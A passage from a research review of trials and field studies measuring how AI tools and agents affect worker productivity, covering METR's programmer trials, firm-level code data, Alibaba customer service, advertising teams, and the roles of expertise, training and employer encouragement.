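With the invented figures for the long task, the result has to be worth at least 49 minutes. If the person catches only half of the failures because they know little about the subject, it has to be worth at least 100 minutes. The office manager could reasonably ask an agent which hotels have raised their prices, because the manager could confirm the answer with a few receipts. Advice on how to treat the hotel bills for tax would need to be worth much more, because the manager would have trouble recognising a wrong answer.

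Choudhuri and colleagues warn that this problem could grow with use. They worry that developers who take on more and more unfamiliar work will become "hollow orchestrators", approving results they can no longer judge. Their survey doesn't measure how often this happens.

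## What trials and field studies of agents have found

The cost model shows when handing over a task could save time, but its examples use invented numbers. Studies of real workers report results ranging from tasks taking 19% longer with AI to people producing 50% more with an agent than with a human partner. The best-known studies are of programmers, and METR has run several of them.

### METR's trial in early 2025

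Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in their own open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and contribute to). METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Nearly all the programmers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet.

Programmers in METR's (2026) study took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. The confidence interval, meaning the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, was 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

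METR also analysed 146 hours of screen recordings, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*. With AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up. But writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and sitting idle took up more time than they had saved. METR found no single cause for the slowdown. It examined 20 possible explanations and judged five likely to have contributed.

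Inexperience with Cursor may have affected the result. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, 44% of the programmers had never used it, and most of the others had used it for no more than 50 hours. The trial also tested the effect of allowing programmers to use AI rather than the effect of delegating work to it, since they decided how much of each task to hand over.

In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant thought it plausible that early-2025 tools slowed people down on tasks like these, but expected readers to draw broader conclusions than the trial supports. The participant was also less confident in their own sense that AI speeds them up now.

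### The repeat in late 2025

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when many programmers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust the second trial's design.

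| Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so on these data alone AI might have made no difference. The estimate moved from 19% longer to 18% shorter, but the two intervals overlap slightly, and only ten people took part in both trials. Based on conversations with participants, Becker and colleagues think AI likely helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but they consider the trial very weak evidence of how much more.

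### How refusing to work without AI biases a trial

Some programmers refused to join METR's second trial or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which can lower the measured gain.

Suppose ten programmers each have ten tasks. An ordinary task takes 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI. A task that suits an agent takes 6 hours by hand and 1.5 hours with AI. Eight of the programmers each have eight ordinary tasks and two that suit an agent. The other two are enthusiasts who have arranged their work around agents, and each has four ordinary tasks and six that suit an agent.

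If everyone submitted every task and finished it as instructed, the trial would find that AI cuts the average time by 45%. Three things then go wrong, one after another:

1. The two enthusiasts decline to join.
2. Each of the others holds back one of the two tasks that suit an agent, to avoid the risk of having to do it by hand.
3. METR assigns half of the remaining tasks to be done by hand, and the programmers abandon half of the long ones.

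| Tasks left in the trial | Average by hand | Average with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 187 minutes | 103 minutes | 45% |
| After the enthusiasts decline | 168 minutes | 104 minutes | 38% |
| After the others hold back tasks | 147 minutes | 106 minutes | 28% |
| After some abandon long tasks | 134 minutes | 106 minutes | 21% |

The average time with AI hardly changes, but the measured saving falls by more than half because the tasks that take longest by hand drop out, which makes working by hand look faster than it is. Random assignment can't correct for the first two problems because they happen before METR assigns anything.

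METR saw all three problems in its second trial. One programmer completed none of the tasks they were supposed to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. This probably made more people refuse, but METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the main reason.

The missing tasks bias the estimate downward only if programmers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and in the first trial they were badly wrong about its average effect. TFD (2026) reanalysed data from the later experiment in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found that AI made programmers about 6% faster across the whole sample and 12% faster on tasks where they had predicted a substantial saving. Their predictions were therefore somewhat informative, and the missing tasks would probably have raised the estimate. But 12% is far below what many programmers say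 they gain. The tasks with the largest expected savings are missing from the data, so the reanalysis can't show whether those expectations were right.

METR points out that most programmers and most tasks stayed in the trial, which limits the bias. The estimate may be reasonable for typical programmers but much too low for the heaviest users of agents.

### Time per task when several agents run at once

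Measuring time per task can also leave out much of an agent's benefit. Suppose a task takes a programmer an hour and a half by hand and two hours with an agent. A programmer who does one task at a time takes a third longer with the agent. But if the programmer can instruct and check three agents running at once, the programmer finishes three tasks in two hours, compared with four and a half by hand.

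METR's trials recorded tasks one at a time, so they would not have captured this gain properly. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR's study of seven of its own staff, offers some evidence that it matters. The person with the largest estimated saving averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

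That result comes from one person, and the estimates are probably too high. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken by hand, and its estimates were longer than the staff's own in most of the 34 cases where staff made them. For one staff member, about 47% of the estimated time in a sample of eight pull requests was for work they would not have done without AI. Running more agents may mean doing more work of that kind.

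### What METR has tried since

METR has since turned to methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. From February to April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much as without AI. For one of these questions, respondents estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, an employer would have to hire to replace them.

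Respondents found these questions difficult. METR worded two of the value questions to get about the same answer, but the answers differed noticeably. The sample is also weak, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

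The first trial gives a rough idea of how much to discount such answers. Programmers there believed AI had cut their working time to 80% of what it would have been, but AI had raised it to 119%, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents overstated their gains by the same factor, a threefold gain in speed would really be twofold, and the gain in value would be between nothing and about a third. There is no particular reason to expect the same error from different people using better tools, but it shows how far the survey's medians could fall and still fit METR's other results.

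METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of its newest experiment, which compares people given different AI models. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for training a language model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast.

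People have little reason to refuse such a trial, and because the task is fixed, they can't switch to work that suits the agent. But METR's design doesn't include a comparison with working by hand. The result also comes from a single task with an unusually clear goal, since anyone can measure how long a script takes to run.

METR has also studied a whole organisation, spending 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its researchers reviewed performance data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

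If that is right, Anthropic is a case where faster individual work led to faster progress overall. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Lorica adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative.

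Epoch AI used public records to look for a similar acceleration at OpenAI. It asked three language models how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to write each change to the public code of Codex. Among 41 core contributors, the share of working days that produced more than 24 hours of estimated work rose from 1% in the last quarter of 2025 to 8% in the second quarter of 2026. No one could write that much by hand in a day, so unless the estimates are far too high, the engineers almost certainly had substantial help. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have written less code or different code.

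### Merged code and finished work at companies

Companies' records cover far more people than a trial can, and they include work that people do with several agents at once. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises a study by Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, who compared 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with eight that did not. Cursor released an agent in November 2024 and later made it the default way to generate code. After the agent became the default, the number of changes merged each week rose 39% in the organisations with access relative to those without.

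Quality did not visibly suffer, as organisations did not undo significantly more of their changes over the following six months. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) adds that bug fixes made up a smaller share of the work.

The comparison group had only eight organisations. If merges at one of them had halved for unrelated reasons, the group's average would have fallen by about 6%, and the agent would have appeared to help more than it did. The organisations with Cursor had chosen to buy it, perhaps because they were growing or keen on new tools. A merged change can be of any size, so a team that starts splitting its work into smaller changes would seem more productive. Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, welcomed the findings but cautioned that no single measure yet captures AI's economic effect on software engineering.

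In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) tracked work from code through to finished tasks. They used records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all.

| Outcome | Effect of adopting assistants | Effect of adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
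| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |

Chen and Stratton can rule out that agents increased finished work by more than 12%. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent more changes back for revision. Chen and Stratton also found no sign that firms had started taking on larger tasks, which a count of finished work would not show.

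Assigning more people to review could have helped companies avoid the bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues found in public projects, but Chen and Stratton's results suggest that most companies didn't avoid it. However, the data don't rule out a 12% increase in finished work, which would be valuable to most firms.

The increase in commits is much smaller than in the study by Demirer and colleagues, where interactive agents took the cumulative gain from 40% to 140%. Chen and Stratton think this is because they measure whole firms, including engineers who rarely use the tools. Assuming engineers who didn't use an agent produced the same as before, including them would explain the whole difference only if about one engineer in five had started using one. That seems low for a firm that has bought an agent, so other differences, such as the kind of people who adopt agents on their own initiative,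 probably matter too.

Two other studies raise doubts about code quality. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) examined open-source projects that began using autonomous agents and found that warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 18% and code complexity by about 35%. FeedBagel's *Cursor AI Adoption Increases Development Velocity Temporarily but Raises Code Quality Issues* summarises research on early users of Cursor, whose projects sped up only temporarily. The warnings and complexity persisted and were major reasons for the later slowdown.

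These results don't necessarily contradict Sarkar's. Teams undo a change when it breaks something, but complex code may work and still make the next change harder. If so, six months may be too short to see the full effect on quality.

Sarkar has since worked with Cursor on a study of 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. In Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Cursor reports that developers used AI more as the models improved. Greater use shows that developers found the new models worth using, but it doesn't show how much more work they finished.

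### Customer service at Alibaba

In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a randomised trial of 647 customer service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, in August 2024. For 17 days, a randomly chosen group supervised an AI agent that answered customers' routine questions by itself. These workers could take over a chat at any time, and monitoring software alerted them when one seemed to be going wrong. They handled all other chats themselves, while the remaining workers handled every chat without the agent.

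Routine chats became 16.8% shorter with the agent. Customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, but they rated these chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues then took the chats that the agent had started and compared them with similar ones handled entirely by people.

| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35% | 65% shorter | 0.86 lower |
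| Software flagged a problem the agent could not solve | 44% | 19% longer | No significant change |
| Worker took over without an alert | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 9% | 41% longer | 0.93 lower |

These chats fit the cost model. The agent saved a lot of time when it succeeded, but each failure made the job take longer than if a person had done it from the start. The comparison in the table is less reliable than the trial, because chats that go wrong are often harder to begin with, and matching them on a dozen characteristics may not fully correct for that.

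When workers took over a chat from an AI agent and the customer was already frustrated, they replied more slowly, wrote less and made less effort to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues think these workers saw little chance of rescuing the chat. Workers who stepped in before an alert did better, which suggests that people need to check an agent's work early enough to change the outcome.

The agent also shortened the chats that workers still handled themselves by 1.8%, and customers rated these chats 0.09 points higher, because workers with fewer routine questions switched between chats less often. Chats overall became 3.2% shorter. Only about 6% of chats were routine enough for the agent, so by a rough calculation, the chats that workers kept accounted for more than half of the overall reduction.

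However, the workers handled about three chats at once, so the length of a chat does not equal the time a worker spent on it. The agent also dates from 2024, and a current one would probably fail less often.

### Making advertisements with an agent or a person

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, recruited 2,234 people online and randomly paired each with either another person or an AI agent to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Both kinds of partner could chat, write and edit the text, and choose or generate pictures in a shared workspace. The teams made 11,024 advertisements.

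People working with an agent produced 50% more advertisements per worker than people working in human pairs. If the researchers divided each pair's output between its two members, one person with an agent made about three quarters as many advertisements as two people together. This figure doesn't compare people using an agent with people working alone, so it is more useful to an employer deciding whether to add a person or an agent to a team than to a worker deciding whether to delegate.

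Teams with an agent wrote better text, while human pairs made better images. Ju and Aral then ran the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them about five million times. Better text led more people to click and to keep reading the report, and better images reduced the price of each click. These advantages offset each other, so advertisements from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

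People delegated 17% more work to an agent than to a human partner and made 62% fewer edits to the text themselves. They also sent 62% more messages, with more about the task and fewer that were social. More delegation was associated with better text, but not better images, and with advertisements that were more alike. This similarity would reduce the benefit for an organisation that wants to test ten different ideas, though it might not matter to one that wants a single good advertisement.

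Ju and Aral randomly assigned partners but did not control how much people delegated. People who delegated more may have differed in other ways, so the links between delegation, quality and sameness are weaker evidence than the comparison between teams. The participants were also from the general public, and professional designers might have divided the work differently.

### Consultants, analysts and managers

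The trial closest to ordinary office work tested chatbots on tasks that would suit an agent. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do tasks averaging about 26 minutes. Each person got one of 13 language models or no AI. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7. Acceptable work earned $15, and work graded 5 or higher earned $30.

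With AI, average earnings rose from $0.73 to $1.79 a minute, or 146%. This overstates the gain in value, because moving from a grade of 4 to 5 doubled someone's pay without making the work twice as useful. Without the grade-based bonus, earnings per minute rose by 81%, which reflects speed alone. The average grade rose by 0.6 points.

The benefit depended heavily on the task. Merali calls a task "agentic" if it takes several steps in other programs, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, and "non-agentic" if it is mainly analysis or writing.

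| Effect of AI | Non-agentic tasks | Agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per minute, without bonus | +$0.83 | +$0.18 (not significant) |
| Grade | +0.82 points | +0.27 points (not significant) |
| Earnings per minute, with bonus | +$1.58 | +$0.34 (not significant) |

Participants in the trial did not have agents. They used a chat window with text and few tools, so they had to carry out the steps of the agentic tasks in other programs themselves. The results therefore don't show that agents help little, and Merali warns that the design may underestimate what current models can do on such tasks. The results suggest why a worker who has only tried a chatbot might conclude that AI is no use for a job like reconciling expenses.

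Each year of model progress cut the time people took per task by about 8%. But the quality of people's work with AI did not improve as models advanced, although the quality of the models' work alone did. Merali concludes that people were settling for work that was good enough. The pay scheme may have encouraged this, since a score of 7 earned no more than a 5. The finding still gives some support to OpenAI's view that people don't get everything they could from better models.

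### Where the differences come from

The table groups the results by the tools that people used.

| Tools | Study | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, early 2023 | Noy and Zhang | Time per writing task | 40% less |
| Assistant, 2020–2021 | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Customer issues resolved per hour | 14% more |
| Chatbots, 13 models | Merali | Earnings per minute, with bonus | +$1.58 on non-agentic tasks, no significant change on agentic ones |
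| Early agents | Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba | Length of routine chats | 17% shorter, with lower ratings |
| Early agents | Ju and Aral | Advertisements per worker | 50% more than in human pairs |
| Cursor, early 2025 | METR, first trial | Time per programming task | 19% more |
| Cursor's agent, from late 2024 | LeadDev, on Sarkar | Merged changes per week | 39% more |
| Agents, late 2025 | METR, second trial | Time per programming task | 18% and 4% less, neither significant |
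| Agents, to March 2026 | Chen and Stratton | Pull requests | 23% more |
| Agents, to March 2026 | Chen and Stratton | Finished tasks and projects | No significant change |
| Autocomplete and agents combined | Demirer and colleagues | Commits | 180% more |
| Autocomplete and agents combined | Demirer and colleagues | Releases | 30% more |
| AI tools, early 2026 | METR, survey | Self-reported speed | 3 times as fast |
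| AI tools, early 2026 | METR, survey | Self-reported value | 1.4 to 2 times as much |
| Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6 | METR, pilot | Working time to reach the same result | 1.8 times as fast |

Better tools explain some of the differences. The clearest evidence is METR's pilot, in which only the model varied and the newer one made people 1.8 times as fast. Merali's figure of 8% a year is much smaller, but those participants had only a chat window and short tasks, so they couldn't benefit from a model's ability to work alone for hours. Better tools probably also explain part of the change between METR's two trials, although pay, projects and people's willingness to work without AI changed too.

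The same tools had different effects on different tasks. Merali's participants gained far more on analysis than on work in other programs, and Ju and Aral's agents helped with text but not with images. At Alibaba, the same agent made some routine chats 65% shorter and others 41% longer.

The choice of measure matters at least as much. In the firms Chen and Stratton studied, pull requests rose 23% but finished work showed no detectable increase, over the same period and with the same tools. The programmers in METR's first trial said they were 20% faster, but they were 19% slower when timed.

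Comparisons between studies usually mix these causes. Sarkar's 39% gain and METR's 19% slowdown both come from users of Cursor in roughly the same period, but Sarkar counted the output of whole organisations, while METR timed experts on single tasks in code they knew well. Both results could be right, because an expert might lose time by using an agent on a familiar project while the rest of the organisation merged more changes than before.

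## What raises use and success: expertise, training and encouragement

Most trials compare people who have a tool with people who don't, so they can't explain why many people with access make little use of it. A better way to find out is to change one suspected cause at a time. If people underuse good tools, a short lesson should raise both use and output. If the tools are too hard to use, a better interface should help even without a lesson. If workers have good reasons to hold back, what their employer allows and rewards should matter more. And if other parts of the job limit the gain, any of these changes could raise use without raising finished output much.

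### Who succeeds with Claude Code

Expertise is the hardest of these causes to change, but the evidence on it covers the most people. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, excluding automated runs. One of Anthropic's models classified the transcripts.

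The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or Claude. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions concern how to do it, such as which files to change. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. In the expenses example, the office manager would decide what counts as travel, and the agent would decide how to match the receipts.

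The model also rated each user's expertise from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. The rating applies to the task, not the person's job. An accountant who has never programmed in Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce counts as an expert at that task.

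| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

"Verified success" means that the model classified the user's aim as achieved and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Many useful sessions leave no such evidence, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that the other 70% failed. "Abandoned" means that the session failed and produced no code. The figures are for comparisons between sessions of the same kind, value, subject and month, with software workers separated from everyone else.

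Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate. Someone with a working knowledge of the subject does almost as well as an expert.

Experts also got more work out of each request. A typical request from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice. Much of that gap arose because experts and novices were doing different work. After adjusting for those differences, Anthropic found that each step up the five-point scale added 9% more actions and 13% more output, or about 41% more actions and 63% more output from novice to expert.

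Being a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, and people in other occupations 29%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, but this may be because managers are more likely to tell the agent when they got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success. This is encouraging for an office manager who knows the expense rules but can't write code, but people outside software who chose to use a coding agent at this stage were probably more technical than most of their colleagues.

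### How the ratings could create the link

The model rated expertise and success from the same transcripts, which could make them correlate even if expertise made no difference. When a session goes badly, Claude may have to correct the user more often, and the user may give vaguer directions out of frustration, both of which would make a knowledgeable person look like a novice.

Suppose equally knowledgeable people have 1,000 sessions, and 250 end in verified success. The model mislabels the user as a novice in 10% of the successful sessions and 20% of the others. That makes 175 sessions with users labeled as novices, of which 25 (14%) succeed. Of the remaining 825 sessions, 225 (27%) succeed. The difference is close to the gap Anthropic reports between novices and intermediate users.

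Requiring hard evidence of success doesn't solve this problem, because the error in the example is in the expertise rating. Comparing similar tasks doesn't solve it either. Anthropic found that its model's ratings agreed with a stronger model's in most sessions, but both models could make the same mistake. A better test would rate expertise from the user's opening request alone, so that the outcome of the session couldn't affect the rating.

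### Experienced programmers and agents

Sarkar's study of Cursor users avoids this problem because it measures experience in years of work. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often. The difference remained after Sarkar adjusted for role, seniority and sector. Experienced developers were also slightly more likely to ask for a plan before any code, and developers who did so accepted more of the results.

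The effect is small. If a junior developer accepted 50 of every 100 changes, a colleague with 6.6 more years of experience would accept about 53. Acceptance is also a weak measure of quality. Designers accepted code 14% more often than engineers, probably because they asked for simpler changes or noticed fewer faults, not because the agent wrote better code for them. But Sarkar's study and Anthropic's have different weaknesses and similar results, so expertise probably helps people use agents.

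Earlier tools showed the opposite pattern, with less experienced workers more likely to accept autocomplete suggestions. In trials of code completion with 4,867 developers at three companies, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) found that less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it. Novices also gained most from the customer-support assistant from the same period.

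This is probably because assistants and agents leave different parts of the work to the person. In customer support, the customer has already put the question into words, and the assistant provides the knowledge a novice lacks by suggesting what an experienced colleague might reply. An agent can do much more of the work, but someone has to specify the result and judge it, and novices are worse at both.

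Some of this skill may come more from knowing how to use AI than from knowing the subject. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) uses the term "AI interaction competence" for practical skills such as writing precise requests and checking the output. Anthropic's rating is based on these same habits, so it can't separate this competence from knowledge of the subject. Employers could teach people to write better requests in a few days, but teaching them accounting would take longer. MIT's researchers concluded from their work with companies that users still need to know enough about a field to check what AI produces.

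Using AI does not necessarily build that knowledge. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) gave some of 1,174 adults, chosen at random, an AI assistant for a business problem. The assistant narrowed the gap between people with more and less education. Those who used it intensively did well regardless of their own effort. But in a later exercise without AI, intensive users did substantially better only if they had also worked hard on the first task. The researchers did not control how much effort people made, so diligent people may have done better at both tasks anyway.

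The results on expertise partly support OpenAI's view, since people in many occupations can get good work from an agent without being programmers or leading experts. But novices may struggle because they lack knowledge of the subject, which they won't gain just by using AI more. They also have good reason to hesitate before delegating tasks they can't check.

### Access and ten minutes of training

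In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) tested the effect of brief training. They randomly assigned 164 law students to three groups for an exam on spotting the legal issues in a case. One group had no AI, one had optional access to a chatbot, and one had optional access and about ten minutes of training.

Training raised the share of students who used the chatbot from 26% to 41%. Students with training scored 0.27 grade points (about a third of a letter grade) higher than those with access alone. Students who had access but no training did no better than students without AI, and they wrote shorter answers.

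This is some of the best evidence that people underuse a tool they could benefit from. But the gain in grades looks too large to come from extra use alone. If training helped only by persuading another 15% of students to use the chatbot, those students would have had to gain an average of 1.8 grade points (0.27 divided by 0.15), or about two letter grades. The training may also have helped students who would have used the chatbot anyway, although Chen and Bao's estimates suggest that it worked mainly by increasing use. Chance may have played a part too, because in groups of equal size the rise in use comes to only about eight students.

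Most of the trained students still didn't use the chatbot. That could be sensible in an exam, because learning to trust a new tool takes time and a false legal claim could lower the grade.

Access alone raised use more in the large trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which lasted six months rather than one exam. Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, which summarises a 2026 update of the trial, reports that 80% of workers with a licence used Copilot in the second half of the trial. The researchers still found no clear change in the tasks people did.

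### Telling people what AI can do

Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, tested whether workers would use AI more if they knew how much it could help. In a survey of 100,000 Danish workers, they told some how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save in their job. The information made these workers more optimistic about the tool and more inclined to use it, but had little effect on whether they actually did.

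Among workers who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took, 50% to 60% did not intend to use it for that task, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Humlum works. Only 10% cited fear of being replaced, while more cited restrictions from their employer or a need for training. This is evidence against the simplest version of OpenAI's argument, that people would use AI more if they knew what it could do. It fits better with workers having practical reasons not to use AI, although the tools were much weaker then.

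Examples of how other companies use AI had a much larger effect on start-ups. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. All of them received credits to pay for AI, access to leading models, and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended general entrepreneurship workshops.

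The start-ups that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the others did, mainly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They did not want to hire more people than the others, and they sought 39.5% less outside investment.

The gains were largest among the top 10% of firms, so the revenue figure doesn't mean that the typical start-up nearly doubled its sales. For example, if 100 start-ups would each have earned $1,000 but two of them earned an extra $45,000 each, average revenue would be 1.9 times as high, even though the other 98 gained nothing. One start-up in the experiment went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme after it built an AI system that sorted work, checked compliance and priced bids.

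Kim and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that people with the same tools can get very different results depending on how they use them. Both groups had technical training, so the missing knowledge was where to use AI. But the experiment also supports the bottleneck argument, because the case studies showed founders how to reorganise a whole company. A founder can change how customers get a price in an afternoon, while an office manager who read the same case studies could not change how the finance director approves expenses.

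### Changing how people work with the tool

Employers can also tell people how to use AI, but this can do harm. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments at a training day for 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Microsoft Copilot.

In the first experiment, pairs of employees had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs worked however they liked. The others had to discuss the plan on a video call, then have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript.

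| | Worked as they liked | Followed the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that produced a plan | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average score, out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| Average length | 740 words | 454 words |

If a missing plan counts as zero, the average score falls from 15.0 to 7.8. Part of the difference in scores arose because the grader, a language model, gave longer documents higher scores. Adjusting for length reduces the gap between finished plans from 5.0 points to 3.3. The pairs following the procedure also all worked in the afternoon and the others in the morning, but tiredness would need an unusually large effect to explain the whole difference.

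Some pairs couldn't connect to the video call. Even those who followed the procedure scored lower than the pairs who worked freely, possibly because Copilot didn't know enough about the company to write a good draft from a conversation. Yet employees in the two groups rated the experience about equally, so a manager relying on a feedback survey would have missed the problem.

The second experiment compared ordinary Copilot training with a session that taught people to treat AI as a "thought partner" by giving it context and feedback over several exchanges. Each person then wrote a response to concerns about AI at the company. The two groups' average scores did not differ significantly, but 77% of the documents handed in by the "thought partner" group got full marks, compared with 62% of those from the other group.

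However, the experiment doesn't show whether the "thought partner" training helped. The researchers chose to look at full marks only after seeing that most documents had received them. Also, 55% of the "thought partner" group handed in nothing, compared with 37% of the other group. Counting those people, 35% of the "thought partner" group and 39% of the other group produced a document with full marks. The "thought partner" group had followed the difficult procedure earlier in the day, which may be why more of them handed in nothing.

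Changing the tool itself worked better. In the Microsoft experiment by Kewenig and colleagues, people wrote better briefs when an interface asked them about their reader, message and aim. On a second brief, without the questions, those who had seen them earlier scored 14.4 out of 39 for how clearly they stated their goals and broke down the task, compared with 11.1 for the others. Both groups took about 11 minutes on the second brief, so the extra time the first group had spent on the first brief went partly into learning.

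People improved without a course, which supports the view that the tools are too hard to use. But many made little effort to write instructions. For the second brief, 37% of those who had seen the questions and 44% of the others pasted in the task's wording, even though the best briefs could win a £20 bonus. The experiment also required everyone to finish the work with AI available, so it can't show whether a better interface would make more people choose to use it.

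### Encouragement from employers

Workers use AI far more when their employer encourages it. In their late-2024 survey of Danish workers, Humlum and Vestergaard asked what employers had done about chatbots and compared similar workers in the same occupations.

| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| None of the three below | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot only | 57% |
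| Provided training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily chatbot use rose from 7% of workers with none of these measures to 18% with encouragement alone and 28% with all three.

In workplaces that encouraged use, chatbot users also reported saving more time and doing better work. Users reported smaller benefits where employers offered training or a company chatbot without encouraging use. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some employers offer these mainly to prevent misuse. A course on what not to type into a chatbot would not teach the office manager how to delegate the expenses.

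Encouragement might matter because it changes what workers can do with the time they save. Humlum told Workplace Insight that when an employer doesn't explicitly encourage AI, workers have little room to tell their boss that it has made them more productive and ask for more work. Encouragement may also reduce workers' fear of blame. Both effects would support the view that many workers have good reasons to hold back from using AI.

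But workers who are keen on AI may be more likely to work for employers who encourage it. Suppose 90% of keen workers and 30% of reluctant ones use chatbots, whatever their employer does. One company encourages AI and has 80 keen workers out of 100, while another doesn't encourage it and has 20 out of 100. Use would be 78% at the first company and 42% at the second, almost the same as the Danish figures, even though encouragement had no effect. An employer might also start encouraging AI because the staff already use it.

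Humlum and Vestergaard call their comparison descriptive but offer some evidence against such extreme sorting. Firm characteristics such as age, size and productivity explain only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within an occupation. The results also hold after adjusting for workers' tasks. They hold, too, when encouragement is measured by colleagues' reports, which makes it less likely that the gap arises because keen users notice encouragement more. None of these checks measures how keen workers were beforehand, so the true effect of encouragement could still be well below the 35-point gap between 41% and 76%.

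Humlum and Vestergaard point out that in the Copilot trial, how much workers used their randomly assigned licences depended heavily on which firm they worked for. Differences in access can't explain this, but differences in how firms are managed or in the work they do could.

Even all three measures together had no detectable effect on pay or hours, though neither shows how much a firm produced.

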